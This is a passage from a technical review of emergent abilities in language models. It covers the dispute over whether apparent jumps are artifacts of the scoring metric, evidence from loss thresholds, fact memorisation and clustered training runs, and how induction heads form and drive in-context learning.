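where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct one, and lower is better. Moving from 0.49 to 0.51 improves it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

However, a threshold on each question produces a jump on a whole test only if many questions cross it at about the same model size, and the metric does not explain why they would. If a hundred questions cross it at a hundred different sizes, the average score climbs gradually.

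Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed jumps under the multiple-choice grade metric. When they used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared. This evidence is direct but limited. According to Berti and colleagues, the comparison covered three tasks, and one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, did not show a jump even under the original metric.

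Wei and colleagues still found jumps under three metrics that give partial credit, BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which compare a text with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that partial credit does not make a metric linear, which is a good answer for at least two of these. In their simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE both dropped sharply after a small rise in token errors, for example from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies the scores for matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. Their reply weakens the rescoring evidence, but it doesn't explain the kink in the transliteration loss, because loss has no such threshold.

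On the multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probability of the correct option rose as the models grew, but so did that of the wrong options. The two separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy then rose substantially. This makes smooth loss curves harder to interpret, because a steadily rising probability for the correct answer may show that a model is getting better at probabilities in general while it still can't tell the right option from the wrong ones.

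In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied this problem using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely different scores tracked training compute. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. When they counted only the probability the model gave to the listed options, the share dropped to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made almost no difference, and accuracy tracked compute even less closely.

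Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2 in 1,000 and the wrong answer 1 in 1,000. A larger model gives the correct answer 4 in 1,000 and the wrong answer 8 in 1,000. The correct answer has become twice as likely, but its share of the two has fallen from two-thirds to one-third, so the larger model gets the question wrong. A Brier score can remove the sharp step from a curve and still leave the result hard to predict, which greatly qualifies the original claim that the jumps come from the metric.

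### Making jumps on purpose in vision models

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to create jumps by changing only the metric. They used image models, in which they knew of no reported jumps.

They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new metric, the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for certain cutoffs the curve jumped. In a second experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the score rose sharply when the network got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. A third experiment, on handwritten digits,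 showed the same pattern, and the effect was clearest when they plotted only a few network sizes.

These experiments show, in several kinds of network, that a harsh metric can make smooth progress look like a jump. They provide much less evidence about what causes the jumps in language models, because showing that a metric can produce a jump does not establish that it produced a particular one.

### Does exact success matter more?

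Wei's main reply is that exact match is often the right metric, even if it distorts the curve. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei thinks giving 37 partial credit because it is closer than −2.591 would be arbitrary and would do little to show whether the model can add. He also argues that benchmarks influence what researchers try to improve, so they should measure the behaviour people want.

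That is a strong argument for reporting exact match, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not really dispute it. They say the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they advise anyone who prefers a harsh metric to use enough test data. Havlík likewise reads their paper as an argument about predictability, not as a call to give up such metrics. But Wei's reply shows only that a jump can matter to users, and a jump can matter to them even if nothing changes abruptly inside the model.

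The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts both points in *Emergent abilities and grokking*. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre. But he denies that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks have the same all-or-nothing structure. In a long chain of reasoning, for example, one mistake can ruin every step after it.

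The same arithmetic applies to steps in a task as to tokens in an answer. If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds on 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.9% on 90%. Exact match is an accurate measure for someone who needs the whole task done, because for them the model goes from useless to fairly dependable while its reliability on each step rises by less than five percentage points.

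Barak's more important point is that the $p^L$ formula is often hard to use for prediction. It is easy to apply to addition because everyone knows the answer consists of digits, but for many real tasks, nobody knows how to break the work into simpler parts with predictable success rates, especially before a model has done it. He concludes that even if we could forecast a model's loss precisely, we might not know which tasks it could solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

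### A smooth curve found afterwards

Wei raises a related objection. He writes that finding a metric that improves smoothly would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score they care about. When he replied to the critics, he had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

The arithmetic experiments did not test whether the jump could be forecast. That would have required estimating $p$ from the three smaller models, extending the trend to 175 billion parameters, raising the result to the power $L$ and comparing it with the largest model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues did make predictions in advance, but only about the shape of the curves and the effect of answer length. Their experiments showed that the jump could be explained once the outputs were available. Researchers have since developed methods for forecasting from small models, and those are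 a better test of whether the jumps are predictable.

With dozens of metrics to choose from, critics and enthusiasts can probably each find one that gives a curve the shape they favor, whether smooth or abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends varying the prompts and the difficulty of the questions as well as the metric, and looking for internal measures of progress that change before the visible jump. A claim of emergence that survives all these checks is much stronger than one that rests on a single accuracy curve.

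Wei also cites results that the metric argument can't easily explain. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. If $p$ rises steadily, $p^L$ must rise too, so exact match cannot turn steady improvement into a decline. Similarly, chain-of-thought prompting does worse than direct answers in small models and much better in large ones, which Wei attributes to small models getting confused when they write out extended reasoning. In both cases, the outputs must have changed in a more complicated way than a steady rise in per-token accuracy.

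### What Schaeffer and colleagues concluded

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, for a fixed task and model family, a researcher can create or remove an apparent emergent ability by choosing the metric, so such abilities "may be creations of the researcher's choices". In their limitations section, they say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages".

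They also discuss a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in which the scaling law has one or more breaks and the abilities really appear abruptly. They write that both explanations could be true, each for different abilities. The bend in GPT-3's addition scores would fit such a break, although eight models are too few to tell.

Schaeffer made stronger claims when publicizing the work. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, he said that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric", and he said of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". Neither statement follows from the experiments. Rescoring four models' sums after the fact doesn't show that anyone can predict a much broader set of abilities in advance.

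The experiments also left out most of the reported cases. PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla were private at the time, which Schaeffer and colleagues list among their limitations. Of the 137 emergent abilities on Wei's list, 42 are BIG-Bench tasks where emergence was first seen in PaLM models, and 51 are MMLU subjects where it was seen in Chinchilla. At least 93 of the 137 rest on models whose answers Schaeffer and colleagues could not collect and rescore.

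## Jumps that remain when the metric is continuous

If scoring rules create the jumps, a continuous metric should remove them. Schaeffer and colleagues could test this on only a few models. Other groups have since trained their own models, which let them save many intermediate versions, control the training text and repeat runs with different seeds. Several still found thresholds. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this literature as showing that a careful choice of metric makes scaling on individual tasks less irregular but not fully regular.

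### Thresholds in pretraining loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger model trained on less. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, therefore plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gives around 60 or 70 points per model, so their curves don't have the wide gaps between points found in GPT-3's addition results.

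The three model sizes fell on the same curve on all twelve benchmarks that Du and colleagues tried. On eight of these, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the maths word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed close to chance on those four.

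A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If loss follows $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$ for a fixed amount of training text, it drops below a threshold $\eta$ once

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A family trained on more of the same text would reach $\eta$ with fewer parameters.

To test the metric explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score. For a question with several options, it adds up the squared errors over all of them:

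$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j} (y_j - q_j)^2$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability that the model gives to option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. One that is always certain of option A scores 0 on the quarter of questions where it is right and 2 on the others, an average of 1.5. Neither model uses the question, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without gaining any exam knowledge. The Brier scores improved before the threshold but fell below 0.75 only after it.

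This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any steadily falling score has to cross 0.75 somewhere. Their other continuous metric, the average probability of the correct option, is more convincing. When the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that ignores the question averages 0.25 no matter how confident it is, so it can't improve on this metric by becoming less overconfident. The average still rose only after loss fell below the threshold.

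Du and colleagues think the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues published for LaMDA have the same problem. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. They had to assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options, so their reading is plausible but not established.

The metric could still explain the threshold on GSM8K, which was not rescored with a continuous metric and whose score depends on the exact final answer after a chain of worked steps. Even on the exams, scores rose gradually once they were above chance, so "jump" is a rather strong word for the bend in the curves.

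The value of 2.2 is also specific to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. It is close to the value of about 2.1 in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, but that may be a coincidence. Du and colleagues could not check the thresholds on public models, because the Pythia models never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released intermediate versions of LLaMA. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can disappear when test data differ from the training data.

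It is unclear why only some benchmarks have a threshold. Learning to answer with a letter is probably not the whole reason, because the reading benchmark RACE also uses multiple-choice exam questions with solved examples in the prompt, and scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the difference, since RACE supplies the passage that a question is about, while MMLU requires knowledge from many fields. But difficulty alone does not explain a flat stretch, because scores on a harder benchmark could be lower and still rise steadily.

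### Why a model may store nothing and then almost everything

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, offer a more specific explanation, at least for facts. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Because these facts are random, a model can only memorize them or guess, and guessing gets 0.44% right.

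They trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with biographies making up between 10% and 40% of the text. For each mix, the smaller models scored near zero, and accuracy rose above 60% soon after the size passed a threshold. The threshold was lower when the share of biographies was higher. They also kept the size at 70 million parameters and varied the share, using three seeds for each setting:

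| Biographies as a share of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The standard deviation between seeds was at most 3.1 points, so chance does not explain the rise. More training did not help below the threshold. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after 16 times as much training, when it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

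The model also had enough room to store the attributes. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that language models can store about two bits of information per parameter. Based on the chance of guessing each attribute, the four attributes other than the birth date take about 30 bits per person, so at that rate all 320,000 sets would fit in roughly five million parameters.

Their explanation is that the biographies compete with the web text for capacity. Suppose a model can store $M$ bits and uses them in whatever way gives the lowest average loss. If it spends them all on web text, the loss on that text is a constant plus $AM^{-\alpha}$. Let $r$ be the biographies' share of the training text. One more bit spent on web text then lowers the overall loss by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-\alpha-1}$, which shrinks as the model grows. One more bit spent on biographies lowers it by $rp$, where $p$ is how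 often a given fact comes up within the biographies, and this stays the same. The web text therefore takes all the capacity until the two amounts are equal, at

$$M_{\text{thres}} = \left(\frac{(1-r)A\alpha}{rp}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

Above this size, the model uses every additional bit of capacity to store biographies until it has stored them all. Accuracy should therefore stay flat, climb steeply over a limited range of sizes and then level off, which is roughly what happened. The calculated curve changes slope abruptly but has no discontinuity.

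The formula also implies that deleting some of the biographies should help, because the remaining ones would come up more often, and Gu and colleagues found that it did. With 1.28 million biographies making up 20% of the text, a model with 410 million parameters got 0.42% of the facts right, no better than guessing. When they cut the collection to 720,000 biographies and kept the 20% share, it got 39.8% right. With 800,000 biographies, only 11% more, it got 1.2% right. I think this is the clearest case of a sharp change in any of these experiments.

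The transitions also appeared in validation loss, which is continuous, so a scoring cutoff cannot have caused them. They are not limited to memorised facts either. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they mixed in problems about the slope of a line, on which a small model reached 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 5% of the possible problems.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact. This threshold should fall with model size as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. To test this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped off. The fitted exponent was 1.15, reasonably close to the 1.28 implied by the loss curve on web text. This counts against the idea that such thresholds are inherently unpredictable.

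Real training text is much less uniform than these biographies. Its facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so they would cross their thresholds at different model sizes, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make transitions harder to see. They repeated only one of their experiments with several seeds, because of the cost.

### A small model learns to spell

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an abrupt change during training in a model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of the correctly spelled words it produced began to rise from 1.5 characters towards 2.5, and several statistics on its word use changed direction. The training and validation loss curves showed no transition.

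Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so avoid the objection about metrics. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, which is exact match applied to each word and can produce the same steep rise.

Hong and Hong's main statistic has a related weakness. They cut the output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. If a fraction $q$ of words are correct and the words are independent, the mean is $21q$ and the variance is $21q(1-q)$, so the ratio is $1-q$. For incorrect words it is $q$. As spelling improves, the first ratio falls from near 1 and the second rises towards 1. Hong and Hong report this pattern as a sign of reorganisation, but it could also appear if the model improved gradually.

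This does not explain the brief reversals around step 250. Still, loss is the only measure in the study that does not depend on complete words, and it changed smoothly. The study also varied training time rather than scale, so it is weak evidence against the metric explanation.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most of these curves come from one training run per setting. Zhao and colleagues got both smooth and abrupt curves on a counting task by changing the seed, and they explain the difference by looking at all the runs of one size together. In their main experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size, which differed only in seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

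Every run failed at the smallest size. At many of the larger sizes, the runs fell into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As the models grew, a larger share of runs fell into the high-accuracy cluster, and accuracy within that cluster also rose.

A simplified example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose that failed runs always score 25% and successful runs 60%, and that larger models succeed more often. The average score is then $25 + 35s$, where $s$ is the chance of success:

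| Model size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 25% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 25% | 35.5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% or 60% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 60% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 60% | 56.5% |

The typical run's score jumps from 25% to 60% around the third size, while the average score rises by seven points at every step. A developer who trains one model of each size never sees the average. If the runs are independent, the five scores have a 57% chance of showing a single clean jump and a 41% chance of including a larger model that does worse than a smaller one. Developers who see a clean jump will still disagree about where it is, because it can fall between any two neighbouring sizes.

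In this account, both sides of the dispute are partly right. A particular model either has the ability or doesn't, so the gap between two models can be real. But the size at which one developer's curve jumps depends partly on luck, and the probability that a model has the ability may be changing gradually with size.

Exact match could also split runs into two groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric. Because averaging the loss over a 40-digit answer would hide one badly wrong digit, they took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged that over the test. The runs still formed two clusters on this metric.

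They found the same pattern in larger models, although they could not afford to train these from scratch many times. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. With 80 seeds for the smaller model, the results depended on the mixture:

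- With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all runs scored around chance or better.

The larger model scored around chance or better in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. The failed runs scored near 0%, rather than the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce a valid answer letter. Loss on the MMLU questions was also clustered, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$), but general training loss had one smooth peak across the same number of seeds.

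This shows that two clusters can occur in a real language model under a continuous metric. But the clusters differed mainly in whether a partly reset model had relearned to answer in the required format. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether knowledge of law or chemistry appears abruptly in a model trained from scratch.

A grammar experiment gives a better idea of what a run in the wrong cluster has learned. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two possible rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the English rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

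On sentences like this, models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs consistently applied the right rule and scored 100%, while some consistently applied the wrong one and scored 0%.

Some changes were abrupt even across the whole set of runs. In the addition task, successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity for the task, and it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Finding such a point can take many training runs, just as detecting a low accuracy can take many test questions. If 1% of runs succeed at some size, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

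The clusters can also explain why scores sometimes get worse before they improve, which the metric argument could not. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as Zhao and colleagues made the models wider. The successful runs kept improving, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

Training settings such as the learning rate also cause such variation, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to them than large ones. When they chose settings at random, 7.9% of models with 4 million parameters came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of models with 134 million. The flat part of a curve may therefore partly reflect small models that failed because their settings were poor. Gu and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for their 70-million-parameter model and saw the same general trends, so poor tuning is a less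 likely explanation for their thresholds.

### What averaging can hide

Sun and Wang's leaderboard analysis found no sharp transitions among thousands of models, which is evidence against such jumps. Their earlier paper with Søgaard, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024), also used statistical tests on a large set of published results to question emergent abilities.

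With so many models, gaps between tested sizes are less of a problem, but pooling different families can smooth out jumps. If ten families each jump from 25% to 60% at different sizes, each jump raises their average score by only 3.5 points, so the pooled curve climbs in small steps even though no family improved gradually.

Sun and Wang treated architecture as a random effect to account for differences between architectures. In its simplest form, this shifts each architecture's whole curve up or down, but it does not line up jumps that happen at different model sizes. Comparing models within one family would avoid this problem. So would plotting scores against loss for models trained on the same text, as Du and colleagues did.

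Their result is still good evidence against a common threshold, a parameter count at which models in general acquire an ability.

Averaging over questions can also hide changes in performance as models scale. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated the easy questions on a benchmark from the hard ones. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved. On easy questions, it improved, got worse and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again.

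### How many jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

A loss curve can be smooth even when a network learns abruptly. Michaud and colleagues showed how in 2023 with their quantization model of neural scaling. The model assumes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not, and that networks learn the most frequently useful skills first.

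Number the skills from the most to the least common, and suppose that the frequency with which skill $k$ is needed falls as $k^{-(a+1)}$, where $a$ is a positive constant. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed. A model that has learned the $n$ most common skills then has a remaining loss proportional to the total frequency of all the others:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \int_{n}^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

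The remaining loss therefore falls as $n^{-a}$. If the number of skills that fit in a model is proportional to its parameter count $N$, the remaining loss falls as $N^{-a}$, the usual form of a scaling law.

Once a model has learned $n$ skills, the next one reduces the remaining loss by a fraction of about $a/n$. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of $a = 0.076$ and 1,000 skills already learned, that is less than a hundredth of a percent. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 skills involves a thousand abrupt changes and lowers the loss by about 5%. No single change would be visible on a loss curve, but a benchmark that depended on one skill would show a jump, while one that drew on hundreds would improve gradually.

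The model also fits the biography experiments. If a network has learned $n$ skills, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to $n^{-(a+1)}$, so the frequency threshold should fall as $N^{-(a+1)}$. Gu and colleagues derived the same form and confirmed it approximately. They assumed a smooth loss curve for web text and derived the thresholds from it, whereas Michaud and colleagues started with abrupt skills and derived a smooth loss curve.

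A smooth loss curve is not evidence against abrupt learning, because both gradual and abrupt learning can produce one. But this doesn't establish that knowledge comes in separate pieces. Other theories also predict power laws, and real skills probably depend on one another and differ in how much they reduce the loss.

### Which senses of "emergent" survive

The experiments give good support to emergence in its simplest sense, that smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it. Du and colleagues found this for exam questions when they ordered models by loss, and Gu and colleagues found it for biographies when they ordered models by size. The clusters of runs qualify this, because an occasional run may still succeed at a size where almost all fail.

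The evidence for sharpness is more mixed. The biographies show a steep rise, and in Zhao and colleagues' work individual runs can jump even though the average over seeds often climbs gradually. Exam scores stayed at chance until a definite point, then rose slowly. Sun and Wang's analysis makes a sharp threshold shared by all families unlikely, and the Shakespeare experiment does not test for sharp changes with scale. The quantization model shows only that sharp changes are possible.

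Whether these abilities can be predicted depends on the forecasting method. The flat part of an exam curve could not have shown where scores would begin to rise, but the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found in one model held for other sizes trained on the same text. Gu and colleagues could forecast how their threshold would move. When runs fall into two clusters, a researcher might forecast the share that succeed, but not the result of a particular run.

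Gu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues deliberately put the relevant material into the training data, so only the exam results provide much evidence about abilities that nobody explicitly trained for. None of these experiments identified a mechanism inside the network, which the complexity-science sense of emergence requires. Researchers have come closer with in-context learning, where they have watched induction heads form during training.

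## How in-context learning arises during training

In-context learning could appear abruptly during a single training run, or it could appear abruptly as models get larger. These are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. GPT-3's addition scores, for example, come from finished models of different sizes. To test whether an ability appears suddenly during training, researchers have to save copies of a model along the way and test each one. If models of every size acquired in-context learning suddenly in the first few percent of training, all the finished models would have it, and a graph of their scores against size would show no jump.

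Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported a similar result in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They followed 34 models through training at Anthropic and connected the change to a specific mechanism, the induction head.

### How an induction head works

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. While the model processes one token, an attention head brings in information from other tokens. It computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each position it can draw on, then gives the most weight to information from positions whose keys match the query.

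Take this sequence, and treat each word as one token:

```
Mara Quill laughed and Mara
```

The name is invented, so the model cannot have memorised it in training. It can still predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and stores what it finds. The position of "Quill" now holds the information that "Mara" came just before, and the position of "laughed" holds the same information about "Quill".
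2. In a later layer, the query at the final "Mara" matches any position that has "Mara" stored as its predecessor. The induction head therefore attends to "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean, so it works for pairs that never occurred in training. It normally needs two layers, because the key for "Quill" contains information about "Mara" only after the first step.

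Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens twice and measuring how much attention each head pays to the token that should come next. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) use strings of 128 tokens in *What Survives the Reset*. They count a head as an induction head if it puts more than 30% of its attention on the right token, compared with about 0.8% if attention were spread evenly.

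### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at two positions in a text. If a model makes good use of what it has already read, later tokens should be easier to predict than earlier ones. Their score is the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The score was below 0.15 early in training, then rose to about 0.4 within a few billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of the run. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. In the largest models, the rise came 1 or 2% of the way through training.

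Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning. The score is a difference between two losses, so it has no pass mark that could make gradual progress look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about metrics therefore does not explain this change.

Individual predictions also changed as induction heads would change them. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

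Two things that happen together may still have a common cause. For instance, models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. In the first, they changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

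$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. A single layer can now implement an induction head, because the key for "Quill" contains information about "Mara". With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues also switched off individual heads in trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results were less clear in small models that also had multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other standard type of layer, because an MLP can combine the outputs of several heads. The researchers did not run this test on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models is correlational.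 It is also low-resolution, because they had only about 15 saved copies of each model.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than with its induction heads intact. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Because the sequences were synthetic, the result does not show how much a model relies on induction heads in ordinary text.

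Fittschen and colleagues tested this on English web text by transplanting the circuit. They copied the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads from a trained 127-million-parameter model into an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, the model with the transplant had 79% of the advantage gained by starting with all the trained model's internal layers. Transplanting the first layer with six random heads gave only 37%.

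They then wrote the circuit by hand, using measurements of the trained model but none of its weights. The model with the handmade circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for one that started with all the trained layers and 88.4 for one that started from scratch. This is strong causal evidence that the circuit improves prediction, although perplexity measures prediction overall, not just in-context learning. Most of the advantage disappeared once the model that started from scratch formed its own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words into training.

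### Does it need a large model?

After the change, Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score was about the same in every model with more than one layer, from tiny two-layer models to the one with 13 billion parameters. By this measure, in-context learning requires a second layer but not large scale, and nothing suggests a further size threshold.

Models of different sizes can have the same score because the score measures the difference in loss between two positions. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both score 0.4, but the large model predicts better at both positions. In the real models, most of the large models' advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, and after that loss fell by a similar amount at every size. Reducing loss by 0.4 is probably harder when it is already low, so a large model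 may be better at using context than a small model with the same score.

The constant score is also compatible with GPT-3's few-shot results on addition, where only the larger models did well. A small model can copy a name from earlier in the text and still be unable to add, however many solved sums are in its prompt. Even very small models can make some use of the context, so the larger models probably did better on those tests because they could do more with it.

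Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what determines when induction heads form. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. What mattered was $B$, the number of sequences the model processes before each update to its weights, and $C$, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads begin to form is roughly

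$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per update, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens.

The formula fitted their own runs closely, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. Applying it to other groups' training runs is a harder test. Fittschen and colleagues trained on 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the formula predicts that induction heads form at about 39 million tokens. This is within the observed range of roughly 21 to 42 million. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, for which the formula predicts about 370 million tokens, but induction heads formed at 1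 to 3 billion. The researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain some of the delay.

Induction heads are therefore an example of an ability that appears abruptly during training, at a point researchers can estimate in advance, at least to within a factor of ten.

### What the training data must contain

Training favors induction heads only when earlier pairs of tokens help the model predict later ones. Aoyama and colleagues varied two properties of the training data, frequency and reliability, to see how much repetition was enough for induction heads to form. Frequency is how often a token reappears in the same sequence. Reliability is the chance that a reappearing token is followed by the same token as before.

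Reliability mattered more. When 10% of tokens were repeats and the same continuation followed 90% of the time, induction heads formed. When 90% were repeats and the same continuation followed 10% of the time, they did not. Both datasets contain the same number of repeated pairs, but in the second an induction head would usually predict the wrong token. They fitted a boundary between success and failure:

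$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. In artificial data where each token was statistically independent of the one before, no head passed the main test for induction heads, even at the highest repetition rates. Models trained on natural text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer also formed none, probably because so few token pairs recur in such short sequences.

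Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 that the distribution of the training data affects whether models use in-context learning or in-weight learning, in which they store the answers in their parameters. According to a summary by Aoyama and colleagues, Chan's team trained models to classify images from a few labelled examples. The models relied more on in-context learning when similar items appeared close together, in bursts, when the items in a class varied, and when labels changed from one sequence to another.

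Natural language has similar properties. A news story may name a person ten times who appears nowhere else in the training data, and "the minister" refers to different people in different articles. In such cases, a model gains little from memorisation and much more from the surrounding text.

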